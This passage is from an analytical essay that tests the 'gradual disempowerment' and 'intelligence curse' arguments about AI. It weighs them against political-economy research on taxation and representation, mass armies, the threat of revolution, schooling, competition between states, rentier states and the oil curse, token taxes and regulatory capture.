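Scholars dispute parts of this account. *Kings as Judges* (2021), by the political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis, argues that England's Parliament took hold because the Crown was strong enough to make nobles attend it, not because a weak king had to bargain. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions whether foreign rivals make rulers extract more, since leaders want as much revenue as they can get regardless. Spruyt's *War, Trade, and State Formation* points out that states outside Europe formed much faster and under very different external pressures. All these doubts also apply to any forecast about AI that relies on Tilly.

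### Taxes that people choose to pay

Margaret Levi's *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) explains why even a powerful ruler might want taxpayers' consent. Levi assumes that rulers try to maximise revenue, but that collecting it is costly and taxpayers have some bargaining power. Her main idea is *quasi-voluntary compliance*, in which taxpayers choose to pay, although the state can punish those it catches not paying. They are more willing to pay if they believe the ruler will keep his side of the bargain and other people are paying too.

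Suppose a household owes 100, and the state catches 5% of evaders and makes them pay the tax plus a fine of 300. Evasion then costs the household 0.05 × 400 = 20 on average, which is less than the tax, so fear alone won't persuade it to pay. The state has to give it other reasons, such as spending the money on things people want. If automated checks of bank records raised the detection rate to 40%, evasion would cost 160 on average, and the household would pay regardless of what it thought of the government.

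Levi's theory, with one number changed, implies one way AI could weaken people's influence even while they still have jobs and pay taxes.

States began to rely less on taxpayers' goodwill long before AI. During the twentieth century, many started making employers deduct income tax from wages. The economists Besley and Persson describe this as an important technical innovation, and say the century arguably brought the biggest increase in state power in history, at least in the ability to raise revenue. Britain and the United States both introduced such systems during the Second World War, and neither became less democratic afterwards. So better enforcement doesn't by itself end representation, at least where voters already have it.

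### More say for owners who can leave

Some taxpayers can move their wealth out of a ruler's reach more easily than others. A merchant can ship her goods to another port, but a farmer can't move his field. Bates and Lien (1985) modelled how this affects government policy in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*. In their model, a government that wants revenue may do better by giving taxpayers policies they like, because they will then be more willing to pay. The more mobile the taxpayers' assets, the more the government gains from this bargain and the more taxpayers can get in return.

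A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a government taxes workers and owners of capital at a fixed rate, and chooses a policy somewhere between what each group wants. A group's taxable income shrinks by a times the square of the distance between that policy and the group's favourite for workers, and by b times the square of that distance for owners. The government loses least if it sets the policy a fraction

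b / (a + b)

of the way from the workers' favourite to the owners'. Here a and b are each group's income multiplied by the share of it that would disappear under the worst policy for that group.

Workers receive 60% of income in the first row of the table, as in the earlier automation example, and 10% in the other rows. In every row, they would withdraw at most a tenth of their income.

| | Workers' income | Owners' income | Most that owners would withdraw | How far policy moves towards owners |
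|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 40 | 40% | 73% |
| After automation, mobile capital | 10 | 90 | 40% | 97% |
| After automation, less mobile capital | 10 | 90 | 10% | 90% |

As machines take over in this example, the government follows the owners more closely than before and nearly ignores everyone else. Bates and Lien's theory thus predicts representation for the owners of compute, which is more specific than predicting that governments will lose touch with people in general. Researchers could test this by checking whether companies that can build their data centres abroad win more concessions on energy, planning and tax than equally rich companies that can't.

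The forecast also implies that owners who couldn't withdraw anything would get no say, however rich they were, because the government could tax them without asking. A finished data centre is hard to move, although its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. A state that runs its own data centres has nobody to bargain with, much like a state funded by oil.

Governments also influence how mobile capital is. *The Third Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts Western states, where investors can still punish politicians by moving their money, with China, where Xi Jinping has partly brought market forces under control. By Bates and Lien's reasoning, the owners of AI companies should have much more political influence in Western states than in China.

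Bates and Lien's article is also a useful precedent for the dispute over repackaging, because they said openly that they were using the techniques of neoclassical economics to explore themes that Marxist writers had developed most clearly. The idea was old, but they used a model to work out precisely who gains control over policy and when. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a broader but less precise claim about taxation and representation, so the older work is more informative on this point.

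### Mass armies and the vote

Rulers have also needed soldiers. Britain's Representation of the People Act of 1918 gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men aged 19 or over who had served in the war. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds for Vietnam. In *Forged Through Fire* (2016), the political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth argue that, from ancient Athens onwards, elites shared power when they needed large numbers of ordinary people to fight, and took it back when they didn't.

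In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), a study of twenty countries over two centuries, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that top tax rates rose steeply in countries that raised mass armies for the world wars. Wider voting rights made much less difference by themselves. In the United States, the top rate of income tax went from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage think the best explanation is an argument about fairness, which held that a state conscripting poor men's labour should also conscript rich men's wealth.

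These theories imply that an army of machines would remove one of the main reasons why elites share power and wealth. The political scientists Ferejohn and Rosenbluth end their book by worrying that drones are reducing the need for manpower, and with it politicians' incentive to listen to voters. This is the military part of the gradual disempowerment argument, which Kulveit and colleagues published more than eight years later. The two arguments reach the same conclusion for the same reason, so in Merton's terms the later version is a full rediscovery rather than an idea the book only hinted at.

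The same literature contains a reason to doubt the conclusion. Scheve, Stasavage and Massimiliano Onorato argued in 2014 that railways made mass armies possible and that precision weapons later made them less useful. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973. Both have since fought wars with fairly small professional forces, and their citizens have kept the vote for half a century. Representation may last once people have it, or governments may have kept listening because they still needed workers and taxpayers. We can't determine which explanation is right from the end of conscription alone, and if it is the second, the test will come only when governments need neither workers nor taxpayers.

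### The threat of revolution

People a ruler doesn't need can still threaten him. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that democracy arises mainly because elites fear revolution.

Let total income be 1 and let the elite's share be θ. Everyone else, whom they call the poor, then has 1 − θ. After a revolution the poor would take everything, but the fighting would destroy a fraction μ of the economy for good, leaving them 1 − μ. So they gain from revolting if

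1 − μ > 1 − θ, which is the same as θ > μ.

The threat of revolution therefore constrains the elite when its share of income exceeds the fraction that a revolution would destroy. Suppose total income is 100 and the elite has 60. A revolution that destroyed half of all income would raise the poor's income from 40 to 50, so the elite has to give them at least 10 to prevent it.

A promise of money may not be enough, because the elite can break it once the crowds have gone home, and the poor know this in advance. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites extend the vote to make the promise credible, since voters can keep demanding redistribution after the crisis. A universal income funded by taxes on AI has the same problem, because an elite with nothing to fear might promise it sincerely and still cut it later.

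AI surveillance enters this model as a higher μ. If the police can identify organisers early, a revolution has to be longer and bloodier to succeed. But automation also raises θ, which makes revolution more attractive:

| | Elite's share (θ) | Share destroyed (μ) | The poor have | The poor would have after a revolution | Does the threat bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 50% | 40 | 50 | Yes |
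| With AI surveillance | 60% | 70% | 40 | 30 | No |
| With surveillance and automation | 90% | 70% | 10 | 30 | Yes |
| With stronger surveillance as well | 90% | 95% | 10 | 5 | No |

In the model, people lose this form of influence only if AI raises the cost of revolution, μ, above the elite's growing share. That could easily happen. For instance, if the rebels couldn't operate the machines they captured, μ would be close to 100%.

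Elites can also pay for repression. If democracy would cost the elite 15 in higher taxes and repression would cost it 20, the elite concedes the vote. If AI cuts the cost of repression to 5, the elite represses instead. Economists have already modelled this effect. In *Economic Origins of Digital Dictatorship and Democracy*, the information technologies that help monopolists extract more from their customers spread to the state and make repression cheaper, so autocracy becomes more attractive to elites. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory also covers the loss of democracy, since elites may stage a coup when the balance of power shifts back towards them.

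The charge of repackaging is very strong here. The claim that AI surveillance weakens citizens only changes the value of a cost already in the model, so it is an application of that model. AI might introduce a new premise by changing who does the repressing, because soldiers sometimes refuse orders.

Cheap weapons also complicate the forecast because they could help rebels as well as governments. According to The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, AI-guided drones will let small groups in parts of Yemen, Pakistan and elsewhere attack infrastructure far from where they operate. That would make a government easier to threaten, though it may also raise μ by making conflict more destructive.

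The model also treats the poor as a single actor. Duvenaud gave Wiblin a reason to think they would be more divided after automation. When people create their own wealth, one person's success takes nothing from others. If everyone lives on a fixed pot of public money, a group that argues well for its own share leaves less for the rest, so people have less reason to want their neighbours to be educated, outspoken or well organised. He conceded that people could still gain together by winning a larger pot.

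### Experiments on taxation and participation

Most evidence for the fiscal contract comes from history, where it is hard to separate the effects of taxes from those of other events. Jonathan Weigel tested one step of the theory in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government sent collectors door to door for a property tax in neighbourhoods chosen by lottery from a total of 356. For most residents, it was the first time the state had registered them or asked them for a formal tax.

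In neighbourhoods with the campaign, 11.6% of owners paid, compared with 0.1% in those without it. Weigel then measured whether people attended public meetings with the government or submitted evaluations of its performance. Participation was about 5 percentage points higher in the neighbourhoods with the campaign, an increase of 31%. People did not take part casually, since it cost the average person roughly a day's household income.

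Laura Paler compared taxes with windfalls in an experiment with nearly 1,900 people in Blora, a district in Java, Indonesia. Interviewers led some people to think of the district's budget as money from their own taxes, and others to think of it as a windfall from outside. The tax group was more willing to monitor the budget and act against the district's leaders. But the difference largely disappeared when people received detailed information about the government's spending.

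Paler's result is moderately good news for a society funded by AI revenue. Citizens who pay no tax may still defend their claim to public money if they can see where it goes, but a government that doesn't need their taxes has less reason to show them.

Both experiments measured what citizens demanded, not whether the government gave in. Fiscal contract theory needs citizens to make demands and governments to concede, and gradual disempowerment is mostly about the second step. Mick Moore, reviewing taxation in poorer countries, thought that more taxation would probably improve governance on balance, but that the effect depended on many things nobody yet understood.

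### Schools that taught obedience

Kulveit and colleagues' discussion of the state draws on Tilly, Levi and the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, who studies why governments built schools. Her findings fit poorly with the account of mass schooling as implicit alignment, in which states educated people because they needed capable workers and soldiers, and those people then had better lives.

In a 2021 article using 200 years of data, she showed that most of the expansion of primary schooling happened before democracy. On average, governments began to regulate primary education about a century before their country first became a democracy. A decade before that transition, over two thirds of children were already at school. Democracy expanded primary schooling where most people had lacked it, but only a quarter of democratising countries were in that position.

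In a 2022 article, Paglayan asked why undemocratic rulers expanded schooling. She compared enrolment in 40 European and Latin American countries between 1828 and 2015, and examined how it changed after civil wars. In the 12 countries that had a civil war under an undemocratic government, enrolment was about 20% before the war. Within 20 years of the war's outbreak, it was 11.2 percentage points higher than it would have been had it followed the trend in countries without a war. Paglayan acknowledges that other upheavals of the time could explain the difference, so she also studied one war closely.

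In 1859 rebels in the Chilean mining province of Atacama rose against the central government and proved hard to defeat. A month after the war, President Manuel Montt told Congress that the masses had "evil passions" and urged it to set up a national system of schools to teach them proper behaviour. Congress passed the law in 1860. The government then built schools mainly in Atacama, and Paglayan estimates that the province would have had 26% fewer schools if it had not rebelled. The government built hardly any more schools in provinces where the army had easily beaten the rebels than in provinces that had stayed loyal.

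The new schools don't seem to have been a concession to the rebels, since they taught Catholic doctrine and the rebels had wanted the Church kept out of state affairs. Nor were they obviously meant to train miners, because neighbouring Coquimbo also had mines and saw no similar expansion in schooling. A textbook of the period taught children that a subject must obey and behave well. In Prussia, Frederick II had wanted country children to learn enough not to steal or murder, but not so much that they would run off to the cities to become clerks.

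The governments Paglayan studied did depend on people's obedience and spent money on them because of it, as Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires. But they spent it to make people easier to rule. A state that needs obedience can get it by serving people's interests or by teaching them to expect less. Her evidence therefore weakens the inference that a state was aligned with its people because it needed them.

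In an interview, Duvenaud traced democracy to rivalry between countries: those that schooled their people and gave them a say in government became richer and stronger in war. But education and political power often came separately, which complicates this history. Prussia was a leader in mass schooling under absolutist rule. England led the Industrial Revolution even though it lagged behind much of Europe in schooling.

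Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* points out that the United States is an exception. Almost all white men could already vote when the public school movement took off in the 1830s, and the country never adopted a national curriculum. Paglayan also does not claim that indoctrination worked. Some rulers who wanted docile subjects may have ended up with literate ones who read pamphlets. If so, people gained from schooling in ways the state did not intend.

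### Competition between states

A ruler may want to treat people well but be unable to if his rivals don't. Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe developed this idea in *Anarchy as Architect*, published in the political science journal International Studies Quarterly (2024). Dafoe had also co-written the 2019 essay that introduced structural risk from AI, so he has contributed to the field from which that research supposedly borrows.

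Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, records the argument as MacInnes presented it that July. A society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes. Competition therefore selects among institutions, and a technology that looks harmless can make people worse off by giving an advantage to institutions that treat them badly.

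Suppose we score societies for welfare and competitiveness, and only those within two points of the highest competitiveness score can survive. At first the best available society scores 6 for welfare and 10 for competitiveness. A new technology then makes it possible for a free society to reach 9 and 11, or an unfree one to reach 3 and 15. Once any state adopts the unfree version, every state needs a competitiveness score of at least 13 to survive, so the free society fails even though it is better on both measures than the best society available before.

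The Intelligence Curse, an essay series by Drago and Laine, retells two of the paper's historical examples. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield, and power became centralised. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of infantry. Power then spread more widely, and the historical record suggests that economic inequality fell.

The selection part of the argument is older. In *Institutional selection in international relations*, Spruyt (1994) argued that sovereign territorial states won out over other kinds of political organisation in Europe partly because they ran their economies more rationally, for instance by standardising weights and measures, and could therefore wage war better. MacInnes and colleagues add the link from technology to welfare with a model that shows when a useful invention will make people worse off,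 which counts as an extension by the standards set out earlier. Kulveit and colleagues then apply this work to AI, citing it and quoting its conclusion that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

Schaeffer was unimpressed by the talk and couldn't tell whether it was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, made a more specific objection straight afterwards. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* reports that he used evolutionary game theory to argue that states can settle into an equilibrium that preserves their citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. The pressure to treat people badly may therefore depend on how many states are serious rivals in AI.

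It also depends on whether unfree states would be stronger. In Acemoglu and Robinson (2017), *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, the state and civil society compete for power, and each has to build its strength to keep pace with the other. States locked in this contest develop greater capacity than despotic ones. If that continued to hold, competition between states would favour societies that can stand up to their governments. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) builds openly on Acemoglu and Robinson's work and warns that AI could upset the balance in either direction, by giving the state too much power to watch and control people or by eroding its legitimacy until it can't govern. A despot who could buy software to do the work of capable administrators might gain the strength that earlier states developed only by contending with their citizens.

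## Rentier states and the intelligence curse

If rulers listen to people because they need tax revenue, a ruler with another source of income should listen less. Researchers can test this in oil states, and several writers on AI use those states to predict how governments funded by AI revenue would behave. The prediction depends on the underlying theory, which political scientists still dispute.

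### Living on rent

The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its present meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran, applying it to states that receive large payments from foreign people, companies or governments. Early in the twentieth century, it had meant a European country that lent money to governments elsewhere. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021) traces the whole field to a brief remark at the end of the essay, where Mahdavy observed that a government that can grow without taxing its citizens becomes independent of them and can more easily bribe or coerce those who object.

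The economist Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition in *The Rentier State* (1987), which he edited with Giacomo Luciani. The Belfer Center (2026) lists his conditions: the income comes from abroad, generating it takes little work, and the government is the main recipient.

Rent can protect a government in three ways. It lets the government keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say. It pays for patronage, such as public jobs and subsidies. It also pays for police and soldiers to repress anyone who remains dissatisfied.

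These mechanisms concern who holds power. The economic resource curse is a separate claim, that resource-rich countries grow more slowly, partly because an oil boom raises the value of the currency and makes their other exports too expensive. Qatar is very rich and undemocratic, so it could have the political problem without the economic one.

### Does oil hinder democracy?

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, ran the first careful statistical test of the political claim. Using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, he tested whether a country's oil wealth, measured by fuel exports as a share of the economy, predicted its democracy score (from 0 to 10) five years later. He controlled for the earlier score, income, the Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

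It did, and a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria was in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points. The effect was largest in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new oilfield exporting $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if the average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ more people and bring the state less money, did not have this effect.

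Ross's evidence on the mechanisms was weaker. When he added a measure of how much governments relied on personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Adding government spending shrank it by 7%, and adding military spending by 6%. So taxation, the mechanism that matters most for the AI argument, accounted for perhaps a sixth of the effect. Its effect also seemed brief, since taxes no longer predicted democracy after two or three years.

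In a footnote that turned out to be important, Ross reported that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used *fixed effects*, a method that compares each country only with itself at other times. This removes the influence of permanent differences between countries, such as colonial history, which might have made the Gulf states autocratic even without oil.

In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo applied this method to data from 1800 to 2006 and found no sign that oil made countries less democratic. They also looked individually at 53 countries that relied on natural resources and concluded that resources had helped or made no difference to 45 of them and might have harmed the other eight.

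Ross revised his view in *The Oil Curse* (2012). He now measured oil income per person, because a poor country with few other exports can look dependent on even a little oil, and he dated the curse from about 1980. In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data. They agreed that there was no strong evidence of a curse before the 1970s, but pointed out that no country produced much oil before 1918 and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies also took most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and began to collect the money themselves.

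Averaging over the whole period could hide a strong recent effect. If oil had no effect for 175 years and then lowered democracy scores by 10 points for 30 years, the average would be a drop of only about 1.5 points. Andersen and Ross therefore allowed the effect to change around 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without significant oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it.

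They also objected to the verdict on the 53 countries. Most of those countries had become more democratic, but countries without oil had made much more progress, and Haber and Menaldo had left out that comparison. This objection seems right, because oil could have slowed democratization even in countries that became more democratic.

### Where the dispute stands

Lall used statistical estimates to fill gaps in Haber and Menaldo's data, and the results supported Andersen and Ross. The reason for the change around 1980 is less certain. Andersen and Ross attribute it to nationalisation, and *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2018) compares that explanation with the end of the Cold War. The two explanations have different implications for AI, because only the nationalisation explanation makes it crucial that the state itself collects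 the income.

The best recent evidence for the resource curse comes from countries whose oil is running out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries past their peak year of production. Ten years later, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers, and by about 13 points among countries that peaked after 1980. As the theory predicts, government revenue fell, protests for democracy became more common and elections became more competitive. These countries still remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

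Smith and Waldner are more sceptical, arguing that the curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula and that elsewhere oil may even have helped new democracies to last. Since the early 1980s, Latin America's oil producers have become democratic while the Middle East's have stayed autocratic. Even the Gulf monarchies don't always follow the theory. Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds* (2019) describes Jim Krane's research on how they cut subsidies and raised taxes, which rentier theory suggests they could not safely do. But taxes remain a sensitive issue there, and the Belfer Center notes that Kuwait and Qatar have yet to introduce the value-added tax planned for the whole region.

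Guyana, which discovered vast offshore oil in 2015, is a recent case. Oil revenue more than quadrupled the national budget between 2020 and 2025. In 2020 the country had a serious democratic crisis when the government refused for five months to accept that it had lost an election. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll (2026) interviewed 11 politicians, diplomats and other experts, and examined the country's earlier history. They attribute the crisis to winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided society, and to parties with little commitment to democracy. Guyana had both problems long before it had oil. But a few years of large revenues are too few to rule out a slower effect on its democracy.

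Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, think researchers may be further from agreement about oil's political effects than a decade or more earlier. But Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see substantial evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. There is much less evidence that oil turns established democracies into dictatorships.

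### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, turn the comparison with oil into a forecast:

1. AI first replaces junior staff, mostly because companies stop hiring them. Layoffs then move up the hierarchy until some firms have no human employees. Drago and Laine call this "pyramid replacement".
2. AI outperforms even exceptionally talented people, so talent no longer helps anyone to rise in society.
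3. Capital, natural resources and control over AI become far more important than people's work.
4. States and companies that live on AI income no longer gain from educating, employing or supporting people, so they stop doing it.
5. Most people lose their power, gradually or suddenly.

Competition drives the first step, as it does in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%. They reproduce Korinek and Suh's chart of a wage collapse but also mention the scenario in which wages recover.

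The fourth step is the curse. The Intelligence Curse argues that powerful organisations care about people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or rebelling. Drago and Laine consider the objection that parents will always want human teachers. They reply that parents may well want them, but a state that gains nothing from educated workers will have no incentive to fund the schools.

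This reply leaves out the second reason. Parents vote, and a government seeking re-election may fund schools even if it makes no money from them. The forecast therefore depends on voters losing influence over the government, in addition to workers losing their jobs.

Drago and Laine also discuss an awkward comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income, just over $8,000 per person per year. Each country had been ruled by one man since the 1970s, when both were desperately poor. Oman expanded its public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money and most people stayed in extreme poverty.

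Beblawi and Luciani's theory fits Oman, where the ruler bought people off. Equatorial Guinea better fits models in which rulers neglect people they don't need. Drago and Laine take the name and the oil-state examples from Beblawi and Luciani's tradition, but their forecast of neglect comes mostly from the other models. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, Oman's citizens suffered relative disempowerment, while Equatorial Guinea's suffered absolute disempowerment. Rentier income doesn't determine which kind citizens suffer.

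Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who fear a revolt spend more on welfare, which fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Drago and Laine doubt that such fear would protect people from an autocracy with advanced AI, because surveillance and drones could remove the threat of revolt.

Kulveit and colleagues give rentier states only a short paragraph and a later sentence about tax revenue. They cite Beblawi and Luciani and follow them closely in arguing that citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics and that the state uses its wealth to keep elites and the army loyal. They use oil states to illustrate a broader argument about dependence on people, which could hold without the example. Drago and Laine's argument relies much more heavily on oil states. Neither text mentions Haber and Menaldo's challenge when discussing oil states.

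### Norway and Congo

Drago and Laine cite the Democratic Republic of Congo as a warning. It has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals, and nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The example is odd because minerals still in the ground earn no rent, so they can't have freed the government from needing taxpayers. They may, however, have given armed groups something to fight over.

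Norway is the counterexample. It has invested its oil income in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine attribute this success to good government and stress that Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil.

They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022. They write that the intelligence curse will be taking hold once revenue looks more like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or Congo. But by their own figures, Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Congo gets about a third from mining. Since the measure is nearly the same for both countries, we can't use it to tell whether a government is neglecting its people.

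When Drago and Laine posted the series online, a reader rejected the standard story of the resource curse and said that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways to be useful examples. Drago replied by quoting academic work. Terry Lynn Karl argued in 1997 that a state's source of revenue shapes its institutions, so oil exporters come to resemble one another unless they had built a strong state beforehand. The historian Frederick Cooper described oil as a "spigot economy", which needs few workers and enriches whoever controls the tap.

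Drago also quoted Miguel Centeno on nineteenth-century Latin America. Peru's government relied on sales of guano, bird droppings used as fertiliser, and abolished other taxes as if the income would last for ever. In Chile, nitrate and iodine provided half of government revenue by 1900. Centeno argued that such income let states grow without building an efficient administration or dealing much with the society they governed.

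These passages show that Drago and Laine didn't invent the mechanism and that it isn't unique to oil. They don't resolve the reader's objection to using two very different countries as evidence. Oman and Equatorial Guinea would be a better pair, and following one country past its oil peak would be better still. Karl's work both supports and complicates Drago's argument, because, as Smith and Waldner note, she argued that oil had helped keep Venezuela a stable democracy for decades.

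The broader claim about Norway has some statistical support. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy* for the finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries between 1935 and 2014 and found apparent evidence of a curse when they did not control for earlier institutions.

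Norway's example offers only limited reassurance about the United States, even though the US had strong institutions before it had AI. If Norway gets 30% of its revenue from oil, it gets the other 70% elsewhere, much of it from taxing people who work and shop. Its example is evidence that a good government can handle a large windfall while it still needs its citizens, but not of what would happen if it no longer needed them.

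### How closely AI resembles oil

By Beblawi's definition, a United States government living on taxes from American AI companies would hardly be a rentier state. Most of the money would come from inside the country, and companies would receive it before the government did. The only condition such a government would meet is that few people generate the income, and that isn't true yet. Oil production needs few workers, many of them foreign, while AI companies still compete fiercely for skilled engineers. Drago and Laine use Silicon Valley's free meals and laundry as an example of workers' bargaining power, but they forecast that AI will eventually replace those workers too.

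Ownership is probably the most important difference between oil and AI. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil harmed democracy once governments took the profits from private companies. AI today looks more like oil before the 1970s, because private companies hold the resource. By this reasoning, the danger from state revenue would grow if governments nationalised AI or taxed it heavily. Drago and Laine expect the companies themselves to become rentiers that collect a share of all economic activity. Rentier theory doesn't cover that case, because it is about governments.

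An AI company can also shift its profits to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, whereas an oil company can't move an oilfield. A government may therefore struggle to collect the AI income that is supposed to free it from depending on its citizens. And if anyone can download and run a good model, competition may leave little rent for either companies or governments to collect.

### Taxing tokens

In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) apply the analogy to policy. They want researchers to study a tax on the tokens that AI models process. Providers would pay a percentage of each customer's bill to the government where the customer lives, so countries without AI companies of their own would benefit.

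They use a formula from Korinek and Lockwood to show why governments might need the money. The most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of the economy, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to taxes. If ε is 0.5 and labour's share falls from 60% to 10%, as in the earlier example of automation, the maximum falls from about 46% to under 10%.

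Collecting the new tax would be hard because AI companies could under-report their tokens. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers count the tokens independently. If that fails, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, an idea they borrow from Norway's "norm" taxes on oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the models' workings. None of this yet works for companies that run models on their own computers.

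Irwin and colleagues present rentier states as a warning, but describe them less accurately than Drago and Laine do. They write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly false of Saudi Arabia and Oman. They also urge governments to pass the tax before those governments lose all incentive to look after people. But a government without that incentive would still want the revenue, though it would have no incentive to spend it on its citizens.

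If AI income makes governments unresponsive, a new tax on AI could make the problem worse. A token tax might avoid this, because it would apply only to final consumers and companies would probably pass much of the cost on to them. It would work like a sales tax, so the government would still rely on ordinary people's spending. That would help only while people had money of their own. If the state paid everyone's income, the tax would return some of what the state had handed out. Because business use is exempt, a firm could also replace its accountants with AI and pay no token tax on the AI's work.

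### A world without foreign buyers

An oil state can do without its own people's taxes because people elsewhere work, earn money and buy its oil. Its citizens may be able to emigrate to a country that needs them. The state still needs human guards and officials. It also has reason to train its people before the oil runs out. Saudi Arabia, for example, plans to diversify its economy.

Drago and Laine expect AI to remove these protections. AI won't run out, so a government has little reason to prepare for life without it, and production wouldn't peak as it did in the 36 oil countries before they became more democratic. If machines replace people everywhere at once, employers abroad won't need emigrants either. The buyers would increasingly be governments, companies and rich individuals trading with one another.

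Part of the intelligence curse argument applies rentier theory to new facts. The theory already predicts that a government funded by AI can tax people less and listen to them less. But the theory assumes that the money comes from an outside economy that still runs on human work. Another part of the argument extends the theory by changing this premise and removing that outside economy.

Extending the resource curse to AI also weakens the evidence from oil. Some oil states neglect their people, but the doubts about whether oil caused the neglect apply equally to the AI version. Other oil states, such as Norway, don't neglect their people, but a proponent of the intelligence curse can reply that these states still needed them. Neither kind of case shows what happens when a state doesn't need its people, so the strongest claims about AI have to rest on the argument about incentives.

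The finding that oil helps autocracies survive is better established and needs no such leap. It suggests that AI revenue would do more to keep existing dictatorships in power than to turn established democracies into dictatorships, at least while both still need human workers.

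## Public choice: lobbying, capture and the size of the ruling coalition

*Public choice* uses the tools of economics to study politics, treating voters, officials and lobbyists as self-interested. It explains how voters can lose to lobbies even though they outnumber every one of them. This bears on whether a government that no longer needed people's work or taxes would still serve them in order to win elections. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses public choice to examine what AI regulation is likely to achieve, rather than what its supporters intend. Several older results in public choice closely resemble Kulveit and colleagues' claim that economic, political and cultural power reinforce one another.

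### How a few people can defeat many

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups struggle to pursue a shared interest because each member benefits whether or not she helps. The CORE Econ textbook chapter *Citizens and elected leaders as principals and agents* gives the example of a cut in clothing tariffs that costs 500 workers €2,000 each and saves 2 million shoppers €1 each. In total, the shoppers gain twice as much as the workers lose. But the workers will campaign against the cut, while hardly any shopper will bother to send an email supporting it.

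Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), applied this reasoning to government rules. A political party needs votes and resources, and an industry with a lot at stake can offer both. He concluded that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In the early 1930s, for instance, American railways were losing short-haul freight to lorries. Texas and Louisiana set a load limit of 7,000 pounds for lorries that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for those that served only one.

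People now call this *regulatory capture*, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase. It can happen without bribery, for example when regulators rely on an industry's expertise or hope to work there later.

Stigler's claim was too sweeping, and over half of his own statistical estimates on occupational licensing were not significant. The economist Sam Peltzman has defended a milder version. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports his point that rules that make people safer can also favour large firms, because small firms find compliance harder to afford. AI safety rules could easily have this effect. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators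 do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

Competing for favours, which economists call *rent-seeking*, also uses up resources. Gordon Tullock described the problem in 1967 and Anne Krueger named it in 1974. Suppose ten firms want a licence worth 100, and each firm's chance of getting it equals its share of all the money spent on lobbying. Each does best to spend 9, so together they spend 90 competing for it.

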